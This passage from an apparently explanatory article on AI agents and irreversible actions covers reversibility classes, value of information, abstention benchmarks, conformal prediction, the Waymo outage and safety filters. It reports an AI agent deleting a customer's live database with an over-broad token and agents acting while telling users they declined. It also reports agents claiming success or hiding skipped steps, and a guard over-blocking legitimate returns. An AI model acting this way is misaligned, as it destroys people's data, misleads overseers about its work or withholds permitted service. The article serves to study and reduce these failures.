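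The permissions and tools then let this misjudgment destroy live data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane had created it to manage web domains and says Railway gave no warning that it could delete volumes. Crane also says that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious.

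Railway's dashboard allowed users to reverse a volume deletion for 48 hours, but its API, the interface for programs, deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had lost a volume this way eleven days earlier. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. An agent that had read about the window could therefore have wrongly believed that its own API command was reversible.

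The two accounts also differ on the backups. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which says that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and reports that the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab says the command made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. Railway recovered the data, two days later according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026).

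The deletion was not permanent, but neither the agent nor PocketOS could reverse it. The recovery came too late for that Saturday, when customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the API. The same misjudgment would now probably cause only an interruption, if someone noticed it within that window.

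### Kinds of action

Most classifications of actions distinguish some or all of these cases:

| Kind of action | What it takes to undo | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing | Reading a file |
| Exactly reversible | Putting the earlier state back | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | A further action that leaves an acceptable difference | Booking a flight, then cancelling for a fee |
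| Reversible within a time limit | Restoring before the deadline | Deleting a Railway volume |
| Irreversible | Impossible or too expensive | Sending a secret to an outsider |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for an exact undo: somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS case failed the second condition. An email fails the third once someone has read it, even if the sender can delete the message.

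Compensation comes from database research. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into steps and pairing each step with a compensating one. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. For example, if a trip falls through after the flight and then the hotel are booked, the system might cancel the hotel and then the flight, without recovering the fees.

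Being able to undo an action for a limited time helps only if someone notices the mistake before the time runs out. Suppose the agent deletes the database without a backup, but can restore it within 48 hours at a cost of $1,000. If r is the chance that somebody notices in time, deleting is worth −902 + 980r, which is positive only if r is above 92%. That seems likely for a busy customer database. For an archive that the accountants open once a year, 48 hours is almost no protection.

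The agent also has to know whether its action took effect. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests recovery separately from skill at the task, includes one recovery method that cannot check whether an unconfirmed change went through, so it retries a limited number of times. Retrying is much safer if the agent attaches a key to each request and reuses that key when it repeats the request, because the receiving service can then ignore duplicates.

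### Who assigns the class

Three schemes from 2026 classify the actions of language-model agents, and they differ in how much the class depends on the situation.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted a registry of 536 tools with AI assistance. They treat any unlisted tool as irreversible unless its maker has supplied trusted labels. An operator can lower a tool's class by confirming that a saved copy exists. The class can also change with the details of the call and with what the agent has done before. Visiting a web page is normally read-only, but an agent that has just read private data could leak it in the address it visits, so their system treats such visits as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list.

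When Waghmare and Sufi applied this rule to recorded runs, it flagged the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one. A simpler rule that flagged only changes caught 18. The fuller rule caught the other 11 only because it treated web visits as possible leaks.

In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person who knows the domain writes down which tools reverse or compensate for which others. Before each change, a program looks for a sequence of undo steps, checks some of their conditions against the current database, and scores the sequence by its weakest step. It blocks the change if the score is below 0.8.

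*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies what happens when users change their minds while an agent is working. If the new request conflicts with a compensable action the agent has already taken, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. If it conflicts with an irreversible action, the agent cannot fully satisfy the request. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions, but they imply that improving an agent's tools can help in cases where improving its planner can't.

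| | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the class | The researchers, with AI assistance | A person who knows the domain | The researchers, when building the test tools |
| What can change it | Details of the call, saved copies, earlier reads | Conditions in the current database | Nothing |
| Evidence on undoing | Real files, databases and browsers | None, because the undo steps never run | Simulated tools |

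Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service with six mostly small models in three domains. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain, mainly for weaker models handling airline bookings. But one of these models gained 0.080 points with the full version of POLAR and 0.087 when they removed almost all the information about undoing actions, which made POLAR block nearly every change. The benefit may therefore have come from blocking changes in general. In the retail domain, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers can legitimately request and may want even if nobody can reverse them.

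When a user changes a request, Zhai and colleagues' agent keeps all the work it did before the earliest action that conflicts with the new request, and compensates from that action onward. In one run, a user switched from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent out a proposal. The agent kept eight steps of research and drafting and compensated for one message. On average, it discarded 0.8 steps, compared with 11.4 for an agent that started again, and the results were of about the same quality. The 0.8 figure is low partly because the user's change always arrived right after the first action that the agent could not exactly reverse.

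### Whether the class predicts a real undo

Sufi also reviewed a sample of the registry, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Neither set of ratings is known to be correct, so these figures don't measure an error rate. Some of the disagreement was about who must be able to carry out the recovery and whether to count outsiders who might see the change.

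The experiments with real software are more informative. Waghmare and Sufi chose cases that would test particular claims about recovery, so the results do not show how often undoing fails in general:

| Action | Registry class | Result of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a version in Git, a version-control system, during a merge | Exactly reversible | The files returned, but the record of the merge was lost |
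| Creating a database table | Compensable | Deleting the table also erased a row that someone had added later |
| Changing a database row | Irreversible | Writing back a saved value worked, unless someone had changed the row again |
| Closing a browser tab with unsaved text | Hard to recover | Reopening the tab restored plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari |

The classes were wrong about both reversible and irreversible actions, and whether an action could be undone often depended on details that a tool's name does not reveal. The most serious problem was that undoing an action could erase other people's later work. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original exactly but also erased a colleague's later changes to a paragraph. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the colleague's work. If both had changed the same line, the merge program left the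 file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict.

PocketOS had the same difficulty. It had resumed work from its three-month-old copy before Railway recovered the data, so replacing that copy with the recovered database would have erased everything entered after work resumed.

Undoing changes in the environment can leave the agent's memory out of date. If a system restores only the agent's memory, the agent may forget that it has already made a payment and make it again. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the environment and the memory to an earlier point and keeps a record of the failed attempt.

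### Learned reversibility and side-effect penalties

Agents can also learn which changes are reversible. In 2017 Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second policy whose only task was to return the agent to its starting state. If that policy was unlikely to succeed from the state the agent was heading toward, the agent turned back. In 2021 Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two observations came first. For example, if the model always predicts with high confidence that the intact vase came before the broken one, breaking the vase is probably irreversible.

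These methods, like CoLaP's time estimates, are based only on recorded experience, so they may treat a change as permanent just because nobody has reversed it yet.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, reduce an agent's reward when its actions put other states out of reach. In its simplest form, the penalty is

(1/N) Σ max(R(baseline, x) − R(now, x), 0)

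The sum runs over all N possible states x. R is 1 if the agent can reach x from the given state and 0 if it can't, and the baseline is the state that would have resulted from doing nothing. Suppose there are ten states. If emptying a log file puts one of them out of reach, the penalty is 0.1, and if deleting a database puts six out of reach, it is 0.6. A simpler penalty for being unable to return to the starting state would be the same in both cases, so an agent that had already emptied the log would have no further reason to avoid deleting the database.

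The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. If the agent compares the present with the starting state, it has a reason to stop people from making irreversible changes, such as eating their lunch. If it compares the present with what would have happened had it never acted, it may undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt might put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without its help. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only, though they do not regard the method as a complete solution.

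Listing every possible state is impractical outside small test environments. Attainable utility, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. The result depends on which goals the designer includes. Both measures concern what the agent can do, so an agent that locks everyone else out of a database may receive little penalty if it could still let them back in.

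### Uncertainty when failure is permanent

When a robot handles an unfamiliar object, usually nobody has classified its actions in advance. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot experiment and write code for whatever its physics simulator lacks, such as the lift of a balloon. The robot represents each unknown quantity as a range of probable values. Before acting, it simulates every candidate plan with many values from these ranges and chooses the plan that succeeds most often.

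One of the five simulated tasks is to release balloons tied to a box so that the box settles at a certain height. The robot can't take back a release, and if the box rises too far, a balloon bursts on the ceiling. Liang and colleagues compared the full system with a version that used single best estimates and raw observations, and with another that had no built-in way to fit the unknown quantities to its data:

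| Version | Balloon runs solved | Runs solved in the other four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5 of 5 | 20 of 20 |
| Without explicit uncertainty | 3 of 5 | 18 of 20 |
| Without built-in fitting | 2 of 5 | 18 of 20 |

All five failures in the balloon task were bursts. In one run without explicit uncertainty, the robot relied on a simulation that predicted 15 mm of clearance, although earlier attempts had overshot by more than that. The full system used its past errors to reject a release with a small margin. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 mm, a predicted clearance of 15 mm leaves about a 23% chance of hitting the ceiling, but the plan appears safe if the robot considers only its best estimate.

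With only five runs per version, a difference of 5 to 3 could easily be due to chance. The pattern across tasks is somewhat stronger evidence, since the two reduced versions together failed half of their balloon runs but only a tenth of their runs on other tasks. In two tasks where cautious settings or braking could compensate for errors, both reduced versions succeeded in every run, sometimes in fewer steps than the full system.

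An agent could also avoid bursts without modelling uncertainty explicitly. One that had the scene and the physics engine, but none of EMPIRIC's tools for modelling uncertainty, also solved all five balloon runs, in slightly fewer steps. In one run, it wrote its own model of the box's motion to check whether the box would hit the ceiling.

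## Deciding whether to check, ask or decline

Before taking an action it can't undo, an agent can look for more evidence, ask a person or decline. Looking for evidence takes time and money, asking takes someone's attention, and declining means the task doesn't get done.

### The value of information

The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, by learning something before choosing. For a check with several possible results o, it is

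Σ P(o) × (best expected value after result o) − (best expected value now)

where P(o) is the chance of each result. The check is worth running if this amount exceeds its cost.

In the database example, suppose nobody is available to answer questions and there is no room for a backup, so the agent can only delete the database or leave it alone. For $2, it can check whether customers have connected recently. The check gives the right answer 95% of the time for either kind of database. Bayes' rule turns the 2% risk into one of two new figures:

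| Result | Chance of this result | Chance of a live database afterwards | Best choice | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Test copy" | 93.2% | 0.11% | Delete | +46.2 |
| "Live" | 6.8% | 27.9% | Leave it alone | 0 |

The average gain with the check is 0.932 × 46.2 + 0.068 × 0 = 43.1. Without the check, the agent would leave the database alone and gain nothing, so the information is worth $43.10, or $41.10 after paying for the check. Perfect information would be worth $98, because the agent would gain $100 in 98% of cases and nothing in the others.

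The same check is worth less if the agent has a better alternative. If there is room for a backup, the agent can back up the database and then delete it, which is worth $48 without any check. Checking first and leaving the database alone if the result is "live" raises the value to $62.10, a gain of only $14.10.

A check is worthless when no result would change the choice. Suppose a person is available after all. If the result is "test copy", the remaining risk of 0.11% is still above the 0.04% below which deleting beats asking. If the result is "live", asking is worth $52 and leaving the database alone is worth nothing. The agent should ask in both cases, so it would waste the $2 spent on the check, even though the check removes a lot of uncertainty. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) cites an experiment by Seunghan Lee and colleagues in which language models paid for checks that could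 not change their decision.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and never check. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that this happens if the agent scores a check by how much it improves the action already planned. After the $2 check, deleting is worth $46 or about −$13,900, depending on the result, but the average is still −$902, so by this score the check is worth nothing.

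Free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for an agent that reasons correctly from correct beliefs, but Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* that it can if the beliefs are wrong. For example, if the connection log is broken, the check may return "test copy" for every database. An agent that believes the check is 95% reliable will then delete every database it checks and lose $904 on average, whereas it would have left them alone without the check.

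### Running a second check

The agent could run a second $2 check, also right 95% of the time, and delete the database only if both results are "test copy". If the errors are independent, 88.4% of all databases are test copies that pass both checks, and 0.005% are live databases that pass both by mistake. The expected value is 88.4 − 2.5 − 4 = 81.9, which is higher than the expected value of asking.

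If the second check repeats all the mistakes of the first, it adds only its cost:

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Two checks with the same mistakes | 39.1 |
| One check | 41.1 |
| Ask a person | 78 |
| Two independent checks | 81.9 |
| Two independent checks, and ask if they disagree | 89.4 |

Real checks usually fall between fully independent and fully overlapping. Suppose the second check repeats a share m of the first one's mistakes and is still right 95% of the time overall. The plan is then worth 84.2 − 45.1m, so it beats asking only if m is below about 14%. Independent checks already have an m of 5%, which leaves little room for shared errors. Reading a database's name and then its description adds almost nothing if the same person copied both from a template. A second language model may not help much either, since models from different companies made many of the same overconfident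 predictions about programming tasks.

The last row of the table shows a problem with valuing one check at a time. When a person is available, neither check is worth running alone, because the agent would ask the person whatever the result. But running both checks and asking only if they disagree is worth $11.40 more than asking straight away, and the agent asks about 9.5% of databases instead of all of them. If both results are "live", the agent leaves the database alone.

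When no single check is worth running, Wang and colleagues' system, AMV-Guard, looks for pairs of checks that are useful together. In one configuration, adding this search raised the share of safe actions the system allowed from 17% to 100%, without allowing any harmful ones.

### How the stakes change the choice

Whether an agent needs to check a fact depends on what it plans to do with it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a shipping address that an agent stored 60 days ago. The agent can use the address without checking it to send some printed documents, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable, and decline to send the item if it can't.

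They prove that raising the stakes can move an agent from acting, to checking, to declining without a check. The database example shows all three. Here the risk stays at 2%, and the agent has only the $2 check, with nobody to ask and no backup:

| Loss from deleting a live database | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below $363 | Delete without checking |
| $363 to $91,100 | Check, and delete if the result is "test copy" |
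| Above $91,100 | Leave it alone without checking |

At the highest stakes, deleting is still so risky after a "test copy" result that the expected benefit would not justify the effort of checking. A check that took little effort and was always right would remove this last row.

AMV-Guard applies these ideas to remembered facts. It lists the facts that a proposed action relies on, estimates the chance that each is wrong from features such as its age and source, and chooses checks by their value of information. To test it, Wang and colleagues had an agent store facts in a simulated environment with tools such as contacts and messaging. They then changed some of those facts without telling the agent and recorded the first consequential action it proposed. The test had 640 such cases, each run three times:

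| Method | Harmful actions let through | Cases in which the agent acted | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7% | 100% | 0 |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 62.7% | 1.98 |
| Static version of AMV-Guard | 0% | 38.8% | 1.84 |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 44.2% | 1.22 |

Checking everything still let many harmful actions through, probably because some facts had no available check and some checks were unreliable. An agent needs to be able to decline in such cases. In a separate test, the researchers kept the action and the evidence the same and changed only the size of the possible loss. AMV-Guard checked 0% of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium ones and 63% of the high ones.

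The 0% figure covers only the errors that AMV-Guard checks for. Harm still occurred in 7% of all runs, because the agent sometimes planned badly or misread what the user wanted. AMV-Guard also can't check a fact that it fails to list. A person has to supply the losses where the environment gives no signal of how bad an outcome is.

The method was less successful in AppWorld, a second simulated environment, where Wang and colleagues used only part of it. Compared with always acting, it cut harmful actions from 19% to 8%, but it also cut completed tasks from 35.5% to 28%. Checking everything reduced completed tasks to 11%.

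### Prediction sets and KnowNo

Another approach is for the agent to ask whenever more than one option remains plausible. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding which options count as plausible. Developers collect calibration cases, for which they know the right option, and set a cut-off based on the probabilities the model gave to those right options. In a new case, the agent's prediction set contains every option whose probability reaches the cut-off.

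With 99 calibration cases and a target of 95%, the cut-off is the fifth-lowest recorded probability. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, the probability of its right option is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It falls below the cut-off only if it ranks in the lowest five, so the set contains the right option at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although poor probabilities produce larger sets and more questions.

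In 2023, Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind used this method in KnowNo, a planner for robots. A language model proposed several next steps and gave each one a probability, and the robot also considered the option that none was right. If the prediction set contained one step, the robot took it. Otherwise, it asked a person. For example, someone might ask the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. If the cut-off is 12% and the model gives 48% to one bowl and 40% to the other, both are in the prediction set, so the robot asks which one.

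For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrated on whole tasks, using the step at which the model gave the right option its lowest probability. The guarantee covers only the choice of steps, and only if the person answers correctly. The robot may still fail to carry out a step, for example by picking up the right bowl and dropping it.

The 95% is also an average over all cases, including those in which the robot asks. Suppose the robot acts without asking in 20% of cases, and all the sets that miss the right option occur in those cases. Then a quarter of those actions are wrong, even though the overall error rate is 5%.

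In the database example, an agent that always keeps "test copy" as its only option is right 98% of the time. That meets the 95% target, but the agent never asks and deletes every live database. A target strict enough for these stakes would allow errors in at most 0.04% of cases. With fewer than 2,499 calibration cases, the method could guarantee that error rate only by keeping every option, so the agent would always ask.

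The guarantee no longer holds when new cases differ from the calibration cases, for instance because the robot has moved to another kitchen or the developer has replaced the language model. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a partial remedy that adjusts the cut-off after each case, depending on whether the set contained the right answer. This keeps the long-run error rate near the target even if conditions change, but the agent has to find out the right answer each time, and the errors along the way still do damage.

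Later work also tried to reduce needless questions. In 2024 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues gave the language model similar past cases, with explanations of what was ambiguous or unsafe in them, before it rated its options. The prediction sets became more precise, so the robot asked less often when the request was clear. A related method, conformal risk control, limits the average loss instead of the share of misses, so developers can count a serious mistake more heavily than a minor one.

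A prediction set by itself contains no information about stakes. If the kitchen has two identical plastic bowls, both belong in the set, but asking which one to use has no value. An agent that calculates the value of information avoids that question, but the calculation requires nearly correct probabilities, while conformal prediction requires only representative cases.

### Whether agents stop when they should

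An agent that guesses a missing value and happens to be right gets full marks on many benchmarks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that such scoring teaches agents to proceed. They describe three situations that justify a pause:

- A required detail is missing. For example, a user tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much.
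- The agent can't confirm something that the action depends on. It should run one limited check and hand the task to a person if that doesn't settle the matter.
- Nobody has approved a high-impact step. The agent should state the consequences and ask for approval.

In the last situation, the agent needs permission as well as information. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested a program that enforces such pauses, using 144 scenarios and seven model families. The program blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and left 75% to 92% of the authorised scenarios usable.

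*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents decide for themselves whether to act, ask or refuse, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two conflicting records, that means the agent should refuse or ask. The agent scores on a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%.

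Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should complete but only 59% of those they should not. They did worst when evidence conflicted, averaging 28%, and best when they lacked the necessary tools, averaging 67%. They were no more careful with tasks that changed something than with tasks that only required a report.

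Liu and colleagues also compared what the agents did with what they told the user in the tasks they should not complete:

| What the agent did | What it told the user | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | That it was declining, or a question | 59.9% |
| Held back | Neither | 17.8% |
| Acted | Neither | 19.7% |
| Acted | That it was declining | 2.6% |

The behavior in the last row is rare but dangerous, because the user has no reason to look for damage. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in about one in ten tasks that involved changing something. Sometimes the agent noticed the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

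Many failures happened even though the agent had the relevant information. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had already shown the agent the problem. Each model attempted each task only once, and a language model judged the replies. The tested models are older than the best models of late 2026, so current scores may be higher.

An agent can also ask when it doesn't need to. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests this with a simulated in-car assistant that has 58 tools and 19 rules to follow. In 50 of the tasks, the driver's request is ambiguous. If a driver asks for directions to Paris and there are several routes, the assistant should first look for a stored preference, such as always taking the fastest one, and ask only if it finds none. It fails if it guesses wrong or asks an unnecessary question.

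The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, handled only 46% of the ambiguous requests correctly in all three attempts. GPT-5 succeeded at least once on 68% of them but every time on only 36%. In about 90% of the analysed GPT-5 failures, it acted or asked before gathering the information available to it. The simulated driver's mistakes lowered GPT-5's score on ambiguous requests by 8 percentage points in a longer series of five attempts.

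In another 90 tasks, Kirmayr and colleagues removed a tool or data that the assistant needed, so the assistant should have told the driver that it couldn't help. GPT-4.1 often reported success anyway, while GPT-5 more often didn't mention that it had skipped a step, such as the required weather check before opening the sunroof.

### When looking closes off options

All these tests assume that checking is harmless, but some checks change what they examine. For example, an agent could find out whether a database is live by disconnecting it and waiting for complaints. If this has a 2% chance of causing an interruption that costs $1,000, the check costs $20 on average, as much as asking a person.

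Zhang tested whether agents notice such effects, using 60 short stories about time travel. In one, a dance troupe needs a dragon head that has a 70% chance of having been left behind in a hall. The agent can read some records, travel back once and put the head on the van, but it can't change anything it has already read. If it looks at a photo of the hall that shows the head still there, it can no longer move the head, so looking at the photo lowers its best chance of success from 100% to 30%. It still has to read another record to learn where to send the troupe.

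Five models played 30 stories with a harmful record of this kind, 12 times each. In one version, a note under each record stated what reading it would make unchangeable:

| Model | Read the harmful record | Read it despite the notes | Success without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 0% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 4% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 12% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 0% | 67% |
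| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 81% | 45% |
| Best possible play | 0% | 0% | 91% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading had no side effects. They mostly recognized afterwards that they had lost an option by reading, but they didn't consider this beforehand. A general reminder under every record that reading it could rule out some changes worked as well as the specific notes, cutting harmful reads to 1–6% for these three models. Giving the same reminder only once, in the rules, prevented just a third to a half of harmful reads.

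The stories are artificial and contain explicit statements that reading has consequences, which are rare in real systems. Zhang suggests, but has not tested, that a warning in a tool's description may work better than one in an agent's general instructions.

An agent can learn some facts only by taking the action it is considering. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a shop that keeps selling out. Its records show that customers bought everything in stock, but not whether they would have bought more. The shop can find out only by placing a larger order, which loses money if the extra goods don't sell. It can limit that loss by trying larger orders in a few branches for a fixed period. An agent can't limit the loss from irreversible deletions this way.

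### What asking costs

The $78 value of asking assumes that the answer arrives at once. If the full disk costs the company $10 an hour, asking is worth less than backing up and deleting ($48) once the wait exceeds three hours. An agent that asks should therefore have a limit on how long it waits and a plan for what to do if nobody replies.

The $78 figure is also correct only if the person always answers correctly. Out of every 50 databases the agent asks about, 49 on average are test copies, so the person may start to approve deletions out of habit. If the person mistakenly approves deleting a share h of the live databases, asking is worth 78 − 1,000h dollars. At 3%, asking is no better than making a backup, and at 8% it is worse than doing nothing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation erodes the skills and attention people need when it fails.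 They recommend that agents pause only when they have a specific reason, so that people see fewer routine questions.

Human helpers can also become overloaded if many agents are unsure at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each ask a question every two hours, and a person takes a minute to answer each one. That is about eight questions a minute, which 20 people can handle easily. But if one event makes all 1,000 agents ask at the same moment, the last agent waits 50 minutes for its answer.

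On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's driverless taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a remote helper that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many requested confirmation at the same time that a backlog formed, and some taxis added to the congestion while they waited.

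According to The Voice of San Francisco, just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area, and the company recorded 1,593 stoppages there. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide and an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company. Waymo would not tell city supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, so the length of the backlog is unclear.

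Waiting for an answer was an unsafe default here. Fortune (2025) describes how some cars stopped in the middle of junctions and forced others to swerve. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

The order in which helpers answer requests also matters. Some of the taxis were blocking each other, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing them may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately.

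Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It has since changed the system so it can tell all its cars about a regional outage. The cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights, a Waymo manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This suits the problem well because the cars all lacked the same information and one message can supply it, although a wrong message would also reach every car at once.

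## Acting within safety limits and revising the plan

A self-driving car can't stop the traffic around it while it asks for help or finishes a calculation. It has to act on estimates that may be wrong and correct its course as it goes. For errors that an agent can't correct in time, designers add a program that checks each action. They also add a fallback, a prepared action or controller that the agent can switch to.

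### Replanning after each observation

Model predictive control (MPC) is a common way to keep revising a plan. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it, the controller repeats four steps:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Use a model to find the best sequence of actions over a limited horizon, such as the next three seconds.
3. Carry out only the first action.
4. Discard the rest and start again from a new measurement.

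Replanning stops prediction errors from building up. Suppose a car drifts sideways 0.1 m/s faster than its model predicts. If it followed a fixed plan, it would be half a metre off after five seconds. If it measured its position and replanned every tenth of a second, it would be only a centimetre off before each correction.

Replanning cannot correct some errors. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the example of a cart that moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 0.25 m to stop. If the safety zone begins only 0.15 m ahead, the cart will enter it under any plan, however often the controller recalculates.

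With a short planning horizon, an agent may not detect this problem until it is too late. A plan for the next second may be free of collisions and still end with the car at full speed a few metres from a wall. Designers therefore require each plan to end in a state where the agent can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a safe place. This is meant to ensure that a controller with an acceptable plan now will also have one at every later step, a property that *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calls recursive feasibility. The car has this property because, after it carries out the first action of its plan, the rest of that plan, followed by standing still, is an acceptable plan for the next step.

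This argument fails if the road is more slippery than the model assumes, because following the rest of the plan may no longer bring the car to a stop. Robust MPC adds a margin for such errors. If the car may be up to 30 cm off its planned path, for example, the planner keeps the path 30 cm further from every obstacle.

### The condition for a safe action

A safety filter checks each action that a planner or policy proposes, and changes or blocks it if it fails a test. The filter allows an action only if, for every disturbance in the assumed set, a safe continuation still exists. In symbols, it allows action a in state x if

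f(x, a, d) ∈ R for every d in D

Here d is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a loss of grip, and D is the set of disturbances the designer assumes are possible. The next state is f(x, a, d). R is the set of recoverable states, from which some policy can keep the agent out of failure whatever disturbances from D occur. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 15 m/s hasn't hit anything yet, but its state is not in R.

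Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, describes how to find the recoverable states with a safety value. Without disturbances, it satisfies

V(s) = min { h(s), max over a of V(s′) }

The current margin h(s) could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the distance the robot has to keep. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from s onwards, and s is recoverable if V(s) is positive. Because V(s) is a minimum and not a sum of rewards like an ordinary action value, no later good result can make up for a collision. To include disturbances, the agent assumes the worst disturbance d for each action, as in the worst-case rules for choosing between actions.

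An exact calculation on a grid of states is feasible only for simple systems, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Li therefore trained neural networks to estimate the safety value for a humanoid robot from its camera and laser scanner data. Such estimates make the method practical, but the guarantee then holds only as far as the estimates are accurate.

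### A braking example

A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and takes 0.5 seconds to react. If its speed is v and its brakes slow it at b m/s², it needs this distance to stop:

0.5v + v² / (2b)

The stopping distance is about 26 m (7.5 + 18.75) when braking at 6 m/s² on a good surface, and 45 m (7.5 + 37.5) when braking at 3 m/s² on a slippery one.

Suppose the car can see 40 m of clear road, and something may be standing just beyond. If the assumed set includes braking as weak as 3 m/s², the filter can't allow 15 m/s, because the car might need 45 m to stop. The highest speed it can allow is about 14 m/s, the solution of 0.5v + v²/6 = 40. The car has to slow to that speed before its view shortens to 40 m, for instance ahead of a bend.

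The answer depends heavily on the assumed set:

| Weakest braking in the set | Stopping distance from 15 m/s | Highest speed with 40 m of clear view |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 26 m | 19.1 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 45 m | 14.1 m/s |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 120 m | 8.5 m/s |

If the designer always includes ice in the set of possible conditions, the car can go no faster than 31 km/h, even on dry roads. If the set includes a person who may step out 10 m ahead at any moment, the limit is 23 km/h even without ice.

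The guarantee doesn't hold outside the assumed set. Suppose the filter assumes the car can brake at 3 m/s² or more, but the road allows only 2.5 m/s². If the car is going 14 m/s and an obstacle is 40 m away, the car hits it at 5.6 m/s, or at 11.4 m/s on ice. The filter still helps a little, since a car that started at 15 m/s would hit the obstacle at 7.9 m/s on the 2.5 m/s² road.

An agent can sometimes shrink the set by measuring. A car that has just braked at 5 m/s² can reasonably drop 3 m/s² from the set until the surface changes. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to two simulated robot arms that pass a box between them without knowing its weight or friction. The filter simulates the whole plan once with typical values and picks out the riskiest moments. It then recalculates only those moments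 for 2,304 combinations of weight and friction. If the risk is too high, the robot can make a careful probing movement to learn more, or switch to a fallback. This test is weaker than the condition above because the filter averages the risk over the combinations, and an unlikely combination in which the box slips may hardly affect the average.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

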